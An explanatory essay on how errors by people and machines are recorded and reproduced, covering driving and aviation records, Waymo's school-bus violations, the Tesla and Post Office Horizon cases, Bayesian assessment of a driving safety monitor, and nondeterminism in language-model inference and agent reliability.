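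Finding drowsiness before a crash also doesn't prove that it caused the crash. Hankey and colleagues give the example of mirror-checking, which drivers do so often that it will precede many crashes without having caused any. They therefore also coded 20,000 clips of ordinary driving for comparison. The drowsiness figures cover only crashes, so they show what share of crashes involved drowsy drivers, but not how many of those crashes an alert driver would have avoided.

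### What recorders and pilots can report

Aviation keeps better records than road traffic, but until recently it discarded much of what it recorded. Cockpit voice recorders capture the pilots' conversation and sounds such as engine noise, and American rules required them to keep only the last two hours. Crews overwrote the recordings of several serious incidents by continuing to fly. AVBrief's *Final Rule Issued For 25-Hour CVRs* mentions an Air Canada crew at San Francisco who lined up to land on a taxiway full of airliners. The aircraft did not crash, and its later flying overwrote the recording. Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026) describes a new Federal Aviation Administration rule that raises the requirement to 25 hours for new aircraft.

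A complete recording can still leave the cause of an accident unresolved. On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed 35 seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad, and 260 people died. Investigators reported that the engines' fuel control switches had moved to "cutoff", according to The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026). In July 2026 the Indian government said investigators had found nothing wrong with the locking mechanism that guards against accidental movement of the switches and were still examining the thrust control module, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026).

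Thirteen months after the crash, the cause was still officially unsettled, although investigators had a transcript of the cockpit recording and had carried out a psychological autopsy, an attempt to reconstruct a person's state of mind after death. The court filing did not identify that person, according to CNA's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026). Evidence of an aircraft fault would be in the hardware, but if a person moved the switches, no recorder could store the intention that distinguishes a slip from a mistake.

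Confidential reporting fills part of this gap. It lets pilots describe a near miss and what they believed was happening at the time, which a voice recorder captures only if somebody says it aloud. But pilots can report only the errors they noticed, and only some will report them. A hundred reports of a misread altitude could mean that the error is common or that pilots find it easy to admit, so the reports can't show how often it happens. The doubts that Nisbett and Wilson raised also apply to the pilots' explanations, though a promise of confidentiality removes one reason to lie.

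### Giving people the same case twice

Flight simulators make replay possible. An instructor can give every crew the same engine failure and see how many handle it properly. Crews around the world have practised high-altitude stalls this way since the Air France crash. Simulator sessions are closed-loop tests, because the simulated aircraft responds to the pilot's actions and stalls if the pilot pulls the nose up too far. By testing enough crews, an airline can tell whether an error is common or peculiar to one crew.

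But a crew in a simulator expects trouble and knows that nobody will die, so real surprise is hard to reproduce. The instructor also can't return a crew to the moment before its error, because the pilots remember the first attempt. If they do better on the second, nobody can tell whether the original error was a fluke or they learned from it.

One way round this is to wait until people have forgotten the case. For *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 specialists who compare crime-scene fingerprints with prints taken from known people. Each examiner received 25 pairs of prints they had judged about seven months earlier, without being told that the pairs were repeats. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. They deliberately made the test difficult by taking the non-matching pairs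 from searches of an FBI database of more than 58 million people, which is large enough to contain close lookalikes.

The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions (decisions that two prints came from different fingers). When they changed a decision, it was mostly to "inconclusive". They repeated their errors much less often. Of the 226 retested matching pairs that the same examiners had wrongly excluded the first time, they wrongly excluded only 68 (30%) again. They declared a match between prints from different fingers far less often, and they repeated none of the four such errors that the researchers retested.

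However, the examiners wrongly excluded some pairs they had got right before, and their rate of false exclusions had not changed significantly once the researchers allowed for the different mix of cases. Someone cataloguing these errors could therefore predict fairly well how many would occur in the next batch, but would usually be wrong about which pairs would cause them.

The errors weren't purely random either. In the first test, these examiners wrongly excluded 8.8% of the matching pairs they compared. When examiners saw a pair they had wrongly excluded before, they repeated the error at more than three times that rate. The pair itself explains some of this, because a different examiner would have made the same error on it an estimated 19% of the time. The rest probably comes from the examiner, since some were much more prone to false exclusions than others.

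Changes in the examiners over seven months explain little of the inconsistency, because most of it appeared within days. When deciding whether a crime-scene print was good enough to identify anyone, the examiners repeated 92.2% of their decisions when they saw the same print again within days, and 89.7% when they saw it again after seven months.

Researchers can also have examiners keep something like a log. In *Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2016), 170 examiners marked the details they saw in each print as they worked, and about 12 examiners marked each crime-scene print. If two examiners disagree about a match, the marks can show whether they also saw different details. The marks are a better guide than a reason given months later, but they do not show how much weight an examiner gave each detail.

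### Why old findings about people still apply

Human errors are easier to catalogue than machine errors in one respect, because people change more slowly. The eyelid measure in the drowsiness study dates from 1994, and other researchers confirmed in 1998 and 2016 that it predicts drowsiness or lapses of attention. People who learn to drive next year will get sleepy in much the same way as the drivers of 1994, so researchers can already say something useful about their errors.

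The coding scheme for SHRP 2 crashes has a similar history. Researchers at Virginia Tech first wrote it for a study of 100 cars between 2002 and 2005, used it again for teenage drivers, and revised it for SHRP 2. People differ, as the fingerprint examiners did, but a new driver is still much like earlier ones. Waymo's earlier mileage may have become outdated much faster, if Koopman is right about the software change.

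This advantage applies more to the kinds of errors people make than to how often they make them. Dingus, Guo and colleagues concluded from 905 SHRP 2 crashes, in *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, that the causes of crashes had shifted. Mobile phones are one example of how that can happen. Drivers have always looked away from the road, but phones gave them a new reason to do it, so a count from 1980 would be little use for estimating how often it happens now.

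### Against the four requirements

The first requirement is that somebody notices the error, and for human errors this depends mainly on how much harm they cause. Every fatal crash is recorded, but most scraped bumpers aren't, and driving errors that don't cause a collision seldom appear outside studies like SHRP 2. Constant recording could change this and is technically easy, but drivers have to agree to the cameras. Hankey and colleagues had to discard about 685,000 trips because they couldn't show that the driver had consented.

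Human records are weakest at revealing causes that lie in the person's mind. Causes in the surroundings are easier to find, because investigators can compare what many people did in the same place. The British studies of signals passed at danger identified badly placed signals this way, without relying on train drivers' accounts. Ulery and colleagues could likewise identify the pairs of prints that misled many examiners. Deliberate search works on people too, but experts can be poor at guessing where to look. Nisbett and Wilson chose many of their test situations because they expected people to misjudge what had influenced them, and most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect.

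On the third requirement, that entries stay valid, people do better than any machine whose maker keeps updating it.

Estimating how much is missing is hard, even with several sets of records. In the household survey behind the crash figures, drivers had reported 58.4% of damaged vehicles in crashes without injuries to both the police and an insurer, 20.4% to an insurer only, and 5.8% to the police only. If reporting to one were independent of reporting to the other, about 2% of vehicles would have been reported to neither. The survey found 15.3%, presumably because drivers who don't report damage to one tend not to report it to the other. Missing failure modes would be even harder to detect than missing events, since an interviewer can ask people about crashes they did not report, but not about kinds of error that nobody has recognised.

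## Whether the record is enough to explain a machine's error

Driving software calculates what each nearby object is, where it will go next and how the car should respond, and engineers can save all of these results. A camera in a car or cockpit can't record a person's thoughts. But engineers don't save everything the software calculates, and outsiders often can't read what they do save.

### What crash recorders and logs hold

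An ordinary car's crash recorder is usually part of the airbag controller. It keeps overwriting a few seconds of data and saves them only if the car suddenly changes speed, as it does in a collision. Investigators can then read the car's speed, the position of the accelerator, and whether the driver braked and wore a seat belt. The data don't show why a driver braked late. If a car runs a red light but doesn't crash, the recorder saves nothing.

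A driverless car's log can hold much more. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a typical system as a repeating cycle. The software senses the car's surroundings, works out where the car is, identifies objects, predicts their movements, plans a path, checks the plan and acts on it. Each stage uses the results of earlier ones, so a bad plan may come from a wrong prediction or a missed object. To find where the error began, an investigator needs the output of every stage as well as the sensor data and the car's final movement.

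One of those stages is a safety monitor, a program that checks each plan and either allows it or intervenes. Salako and Muhammad made up a short log for one. In one entry, the car is travelling at 14.5 metres per second and an object is 20.9 metres ahead, with the gap closing at 7.3 metres per second, which leaves just under three seconds before a collision. The monitor allowed the plan when it should have intervened. Ideally, the log would hold the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions for every such decision, though Salako and Muhammad accept that this is not always practical.

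Agents built on language models need a different kind of log because they carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine or a company's order database. Suppose an agent cancels the wrong customer's order. The database may have returned the wrong record, or the agent may have misread the right one. An investigator can tell which only if the developer stored the database's response, since the same query a month later may return something else. A developer who rents the model over the internet also needs to record exactly which version answered, because the provider may replace it before anyone investigates.

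Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and developers can store that too. This text may not fully explain an error, because it may not mention everything that influenced the answer. The accounts that Maier's participants gave of the swinging cord had the same problem. The network produces its answer by computing millions of numbers for every word, and developers rarely save them. Engineers can recompute these numbers if they still have the same model and inputs and random variation between runs doesn't change the answer.

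Even those numbers may not explain much. If a car's log shows that a trained network classified a school bus as a delivery van, the engineer knows which stage went wrong, but not what about the bus caused the error.

### The legal minimum

Part 563 of the US federal vehicle regulations does not require a car to have a crash recorder. If a car has one, the recorder must store 15 kinds of data, such as speed, braking and how abruptly the car slowed. None of these describes what a self-driving system detected or planned. For years the recorder had to cover only the five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. A rule that NHTSA issued in December 2024 raised this to 20 seconds and ten readings a second, and gave most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply.

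UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. Japan and European Union members apply it, but the United States does not. The car must record the time whenever the driver switches the system on or off, the system prompts the driver to take over, or the car begins an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators must also be able to tell which software version was running. They can use these records to determine whether the driver or the software was in control, but not why the software steered as it did.

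The EU's AI Act applies to a wider range of machines. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Other high-risk systems must record events that help people spot risks and monitor the system, so the maker decides much of what to log. The rule would usually not cover an agent that tidies spreadsheets, because such an agent would not count as high-risk. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to December 2027 at the latest.

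A company can comply with rules like these and still lack the intermediate result that would explain an error. Driverless-car companies have reason to store far more than the rules require, because their engineers need the data to improve the software. Waymo's school-bus violations are a good test of how much such a company can explain.

### Why Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses

No American rule required Waymo to report the first school-bus violations. NHTSA requires operators of driverless cars to report crashes, but there had been none. The agency began investigating on 17 October 2025 because of a media report. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the NHTSA document that opened the investigation, lists zero incidents reported by the manufacturer.

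Waymo's own monitoring had already caught a case. The company describes it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers file with NHTSA when they recall a product. On 22 September a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Police issued no citation. Waymo recognised only later that this was the first known case of a failure mode. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses with the arm extended, and found a cause.

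A long-standing feature was meant to stop the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. The new predictions led waiting cars to classify themselves as being in the way, and the older feature then made them drive on. According to the recall report, the feature had never caused this behaviour before the August release.

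If a crash recorder had saved anything, it would have shown a car slowing down and speeding up again, just as it would have for an impatient human driver. To find the cause, engineers needed an intermediate result showing that the software had classified the car as an obstruction. They had found it and written a correction by 30 October, less than six weeks after the first known event. Investigators can seldom do this for a human driver. The correction reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

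But the diagnosis seems to have been incomplete. The engineers were studying an increased rate, so the cars had presumably passed some buses with the arm extended before the August release too. Some of those cases may have been lawful, since many states let drivers continue if a median separates them from the bus. The recall report also links only 12 citations to the defect, although Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by 24 November, when the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo about them (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Some of the other violations may not have led to a citation, and Waymo may have judged that some had a different cause.

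The car that prompted NHTSA's investigation is one possible example. According to NHTSA, in Atlanta, also on 22 September, it approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front and down the left side while students were getting off. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (Korosec, 2025) reports that Waymo said the car could not see the bus's flashing lights or stop sign. That is plausible for the moment when the car set off, because the stop arm is on the left of the bus, but it doesn't explain why the car kept going once the arm was beside it. A car that can't see the signals also has a different problem from one that sees them and drives on to get out of the way.

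*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. If any of them happened before the August release, that release cannot have caused them. NHTSA thought there had probably been earlier cases, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

### What happened after the fix

On 5 November Waymo told Austin's school district that its software updates were in place. The district counted five more violations by 20 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. These are weaker evidence that the updates failed than they seem, because Waymo was still updating its cars during most of that period and some of the violations may have involved cars with the old software. The software version in each car's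 log would show which ones did. In a separate investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo which version each car was running at the time of each incident, according to Waymo's reply.

The old software can't explain violations after 17 November, if Waymo is right that every car had the update by then. By early December the district knew of 20 violations in total, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The district then offered Waymo its car park for a test. Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and the test lasted four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that the cars committed another two or three violations after the test.

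The best-documented later case happened on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the initial findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a school bus stopped on an undivided road in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers then overtook the bus.

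The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth human driver passed the bus. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on with the stop arms still extended. The human driver behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

This error belongs in a separate catalogue entry from those in the recall report because it had a different cause. A bystander would see the same thing in both cases, a car that stops for a bus and then leaves too early. But in the recall report the car moved off to avoid being an obstruction, and here a worker gave the car a wrong answer. Making the software less likely to move off to clear the way would not have corrected the worker.

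The worker's answer may not be the whole cause either. The car needed a person to check strobing lights and extended arms in clear daylight, which suggests that its software could not identify the signals with enough confidence. According to Koopman, Waymo told an Austin television station that it had worked with the district to collect data on various light patterns. That is consistent with trouble recognising the lights, but companies collect data for many reasons, and Waymo has not said that this was the cause. Nobody has published an explanation of why the worker answered "No". The worker may have had a poor view, misunderstood the question or clicked the wrong button.

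The machine still left a better record of this human error than the other five drivers did of theirs. Investigators have the question the worker was asked, the worker's answer, the order of events and the city where the worker sat. For the five drivers, they have video from the bus, which doesn't show why the drivers acted as they did.

Another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March, and the NTSB added the event to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*). On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether Waymo's remedy worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over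 School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also try to determine what caused the later incidents.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But a car can commit a violation without getting a citation, and schools were closed for part of that time. A lack of citations is weak evidence in a city without cameras on its school buses. Austin has had them on all 519 of its buses since 2024, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the car, as Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

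NHTSA's finding shows that the repair did not end the violations, and that whatever caused the later ones was either still there or new. The rate may still have dropped a good deal. The period from the arrival of the faulty software to the end of the repair lasted about two months, and the period after it almost a year, so even with the school holidays taken out, most incidents could fall in the second period at a lower rate.

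The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It opened its investigation in January 2026, and Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months from then. Until then, it remains unclear how many of the later violations involved a remote worker, how many began with a failure to recognise the bus's signals, and whether the original defect persisted in some situations that Waymo's engineers did not test.

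### Why a count of failures can mislead

The published counts of violations differ. Austin had counted 24 by mid-January, but Reuters reported 19 in November, and gave six for Atlanta instead of nine. Austin's figures suggest that most of its cases came before the repair was complete, so NHTSA is presumably counting a different set. None of these totals separates the violations by cause.

Missing detail of this kind can distort a safety assessment even when the total is right and the assessor is trying to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad demonstrate this with the safety monitor that allows or blocks a car's plans. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. One assessor has a log that gives the type of each failure, and another has only the number of failures.

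Both use a method called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with probabilities for how often the monitor fails and updates them as evidence comes in. But few people can justify a complete set of starting probabilities. In the conservative version, the assessor considers every set compatible with what they do know, and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would lead to. The result should therefore err on the side of caution.

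In the main example, each assessor begins 90% confident that the monitor fails no more than about once in nine billion decisions. To accept the monitor, each must be 95% confident that its failure rate is below a somewhat looser limit. If the monitor makes no errors, the two logs lead to the same conclusion because there are no failures to sort.

Then, after about 900 billion correct decisions, the monitor fails once, and confidence drops below 95%. The assessor who knows only that a failure occurred needs roughly ten billion more correct decisions to get back to 95%, while the assessor who knows the type of failure needs about ten trillion.

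The gap arises because the two assessors give the same event different probabilities. Let *p* be the probability of a needless intervention and *q* the probability of a missed danger. If the log records one failure of unknown type in *n* decisions, the probability of that record is proportional to (*p* + *q*)(1 − *p* − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹. If the log identifies the failure as a missed danger, the first factor is *q*.

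That change gives a sceptic a much stronger argument. The sceptic can say that if the monitor is good enough, nearly all its rare failures would be needless interventions, and it would miss a danger only once in 10¹⁵ decisions, the lowest rate the example allows. If the monitor is not good enough, the sceptic can say that nearly all its failures would be missed dangers, at a rate of about one in nine billion. A missed danger is therefore about 100,000 times as likely if the monitor is not good enough, so it takes a very long run of successes to outweigh one. With only a total count of failures, the sceptic has to compare overall failure rates, which can be almost the same in both cases, so one failure is only weak evidence of which case is true.

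The result is even harsher if the assessor thinks it possible that a good monitor never misses a danger. One missed danger would then prove that the monitor was not good, and no number of later successes could restore the assessor's confidence. The assessor with the vaguer log could still regain confidence, and would accept a monitor that the better-informed assessor would reject.

These figures are worst cases. A less sceptical starting belief might need far fewer successes, and the figures count a monitor's decisions, which do not convert directly into miles. Salako and Muhammad assume that each decision is independent of the others and that every failure is labelled correctly. Their main results also hold only between significant software updates, and a company like Waymo may issue one long before its cars have completed ten trillion decisions. The direction of the error therefore matters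 more than the exact figures. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor with no information on types work through every possible combination of types and use the lowest resulting confidence.

Errors can also be divided into categories other than missed dangers and needless interventions. Waymo, for example, could separate violations in which the car moved to clear the way from those in which it acted on a wrong answer from a remote worker. A thousand correct stops in which no car asked for help would provide good evidence about the first problem but almost none about the second.

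Sorting violations in this way requires the logs, and so does calculating a rate. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer is confident its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars commit perhaps ten times as many school-bus violations as people do. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met, which Waymo can look up in its own data but outsiders can't. Bot Mutiny notes that even NHTSA's total for the incidents is confidential.

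### Who can read the record

*Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, depended partly on data that the car had recorded but the victims' side could not get. In April 2019 a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, dropped a phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction in Key Largo and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

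Tesla blamed the driver, whose foot was on the accelerator. An ordinary crash recorder stores speed and pedal readings, which could support that argument but could not show what Autopilot had detected on the road ahead. The car had recorded that too, and within minutes of the crash it sent the data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy.

For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the data. The *Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that their lawyers eventually hired a hacker, who found traces of the missing files in a copy of the memory from the car's computer. Tesla then located the data on its own servers. Its lawyers blamed clumsiness and denied intending to hide evidence. Also in August 2025, a jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The evidence existed within minutes of the crash, but the victims' side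 needed about five years to obtain it.

The Post Office scandal in Britain involved a complete catalogue of errors rather than the log of one crash. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in thousands of branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, who ran the branch and was self-employed, responsible for it. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon, many for theft or false accounting.

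Fujitsu's support engineers kept a Known Error Log that described faults in Horizon, how to recognise them and what to do about them, so it was close to being a catalogue in the full sense. One fault could make a branch's accounts count the same transfer twice. In a 2006 email, which the High Court quoted in its judgment of December 2019, a Fujitsu engineer wrote that this fault had been around for years and affected a number of branches most weeks.

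A subpostmaster on trial badly needed that kind of information. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, and that evidence was in a log that belonged to the Post Office's supplier. When 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, it at first resisted giving them the log. Their experts eventually studied it, and the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office for failing to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems. Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

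The log did help the engineers, who could look up a fault and apply the known remedy. Meanwhile, helpline staff told many subpostmasters who rang about a shortfall that nobody else had the problem.

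## Whether the same error returns when the machine is run again

Re-running software to narrow down what triggers an error works best when the same inputs always give the same output. The same is true of the "what if" method that Kleinberg and colleagues recommend for hiring algorithms. But a language model often gives a different answer when it is run again on the same input, even after the developer has switched off all deliberate randomness.

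### Why one question can get two answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 50,000 or more, and converts the scores into probabilities. Usually the software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A program generates the draw from a starting number called a seed, so it is not truly random. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, a run with the same seed produces the same text if everything else stays the same.

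Developers can also remove the draw by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, the same question often gets different answers because of the way computers add.

Computers store most of a language model's numbers with only a few significant digits, so they have to round the result of almost every addition, and the total can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. In this format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078 because it is slightly nearer to 1.0078 than to 1. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result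 rounds down to 1, and it rounds down to 1 again after the computer adds 0.0027.

Longer sums can have many possible totals. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results. It published the test in September 2025 in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which also explains why the order changes between runs.

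Language models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which divide each calculation among many cores. The software that runs the models nearly always fixes the order in which it combines the cores' results. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times, every result was the same down to the last bit. This is evidence against the usual theory, held by many engineers, that runs differ because a GPU adds up the cores' results in whatever order they finish.

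The order in which the software adds numbers depends on how many requests the server is handling. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. A large batch has enough sums that each core can be given whole ones. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives the pieces to different cores and combines the results. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding. A user who asks the same question at a busy hour and at a quiet one can get slightly different probabilities, even though the other users' requests don't enter the calculation.

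These differences are tiny and usually don't matter, because the most probable token is far ahead of the others. But sometimes two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the software picked a different word.

Each word a language model produces becomes part of the input for every later word. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and again in batches of changing size, then compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. Typically hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched all the way through. After the first difference, most pairs of answers differed again almost immediately.

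According to Thinking Machines, a server that received exactly the same set of requests from all its users would give exactly the same answers. To be certain of recreating an error in one user's answer, an operator would need to know how the server had grouped the requests at every step. The log of that user's conversation doesn't include this grouping, even though it affected the answer.

### How much the answers vary

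Thinking Machines gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with the temperature at zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Queens and New York City are both correct answers for the birthplace, since Queens is part of New York City. Differences in wording matter to an error catalogue only when they make one answer right and another wrong.

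Yuan and colleagues measured how often that happens. They ran four small models with the temperature at zero on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. One was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. On 30 competition mathematics problems, its score had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the set-ups, or nearly three problems. The scores of the two models that don't reason at length varied by less than two points. Longer working contains more near-ties. The length of the reasoning model's answer to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens.

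On a set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model's score varied by only about one point. Its individual answers may have been no more stable, because in a larger set, more of the changes from wrong to right cancel out changes from right to wrong. The average can therefore stay steady while many errors come and go. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much larger ones may vary by different amounts.

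### What repeatable output costs

One remedy is to round less. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared on the 30 problems and became very small on the other tests. But 32-bit numbers take twice as much memory as 16-bit ones, so they also wrote software that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. Finer rounding makes it less likely that a near-tie will be resolved differently, but it doesn't guarantee the same answer.

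Thinking Machines instead rewrote the kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU, so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. These kernels are slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to divide up the work. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. SGLang can also attach a seed to each request, which makes randomly drawn answers repeatable.

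The slowdown can affect users who don't need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once in SGLang, which produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens a second.

LLM-42, a system built by Gond and colleagues, avoids most of this loss. It generates each answer with the ordinary fast kernels, then checks the tokens in blocks of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. It keeps the tokens that match, and if one doesn't, it goes back to the last match and continues from there. Only requests that need a repeatable answer go through the check. With one such request among 11, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second. When every request needed a repeatable answer, it redid at most 11% of the tokens in any test.

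An operator can therefore use repeatable mode for planned work such as safety audits. Errors in ordinary use are harder to reproduce, because nobody knows beforehand which requests will go wrong. Suppose a customer complains about an answer that came from the fast kernels. If an engineer runs the question again in repeatable mode, the model will give the same answer every time, but it may not be the answer the customer received. To be sure of reproducing the error, the operator would have needed to keep repeatable mode on all along. According to Gond and colleagues, operators so far use it mainly for debugging and verification.

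Two systems can also each be perfectly repeatable and still disagree. Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, ran a small model on one GPU and changed only the kernel that multiplies its compressed 8-bit numbers. In the runs that Chen repeated after a restart, each kernel reproduced its own output bit for bit. But in tests of 8, 16 and 64 prompts, the two kernels produced different text for every prompt. The difference arose when the kernels multiplied their whole-number totals by scaling factors and rounded the results. The additions that produced those totals could not have caused it, because adding whole numbers needs no rounding.

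In a follow-up paper, *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) removed the disagreement by allowing only powers of two as scaling factors. Multiplying by a power of two normally causes no rounding in a computer, just as multiplying by ten causes none on paper. The kernels then produced identical text for all eight test prompts at three model sizes, and how well the models predicted text changed by less than half a percent. But a developer has to compress the original model again under this rule, because changing only the scaling factors of an already compressed model made its predictions much worse. For models compressed in the ordinary way, the log should include the kernel's name along with the software version. Chen notes that the software usually chooses the kernel automatically when it starts and records the choice only in its most detailed debugging messages.

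### Agents that succeed on one run and fail on the next

If an agent's output differs by even one word between runs, its next action may differ too. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that asks the customer a clarifying question on one run and looks up the account on another. From then on, the agent has different information in each run. A web page or database may also change between runs, which fixing the random seed can't prevent.

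Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested how often this decides whether an agent succeeds. They ran agents based on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest released in mid-2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 research tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as issuing refunds and changing bookings. They set the temperature to zero where they could, though reasoning models don't offer that setting.

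They measured what they call outcome consistency, which is an agent's average score over all tasks. Each task scores (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Even occasional failures lower the score considerably, so a task at which the agent succeeds in 90% of runs scores 0.64.

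A task that an agent always fails gets the highest score for outcome consistency, which suits a catalogue of errors. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60% of their runs. One always fails at the same 40% of the tasks, so its outcome consistency is 1, and an engineer can list those tasks and look for what they have in common. The other has a 60% chance of success at every task, so its outcome consistency is 0.04. The engineer can learn very little from its failures today about which tasks it will fail at tomorrow.

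Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest were not reliably better on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, so their attempts vary more. Smaller models may also have scored higher because they failed more tasks on every run, which the formula counts as consistency.

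Five runs are too few to detect much inconsistency, so the true scores were probably even lower. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five runs, which would make it look perfectly consistent. On average, five runs of such a task would give a score of about 0.71, when the true score is 0.64.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs per task for an agent that operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% in all ten runs. It failed every run on the other 22% or so, and these failures are easy to reproduce. On about 42% of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

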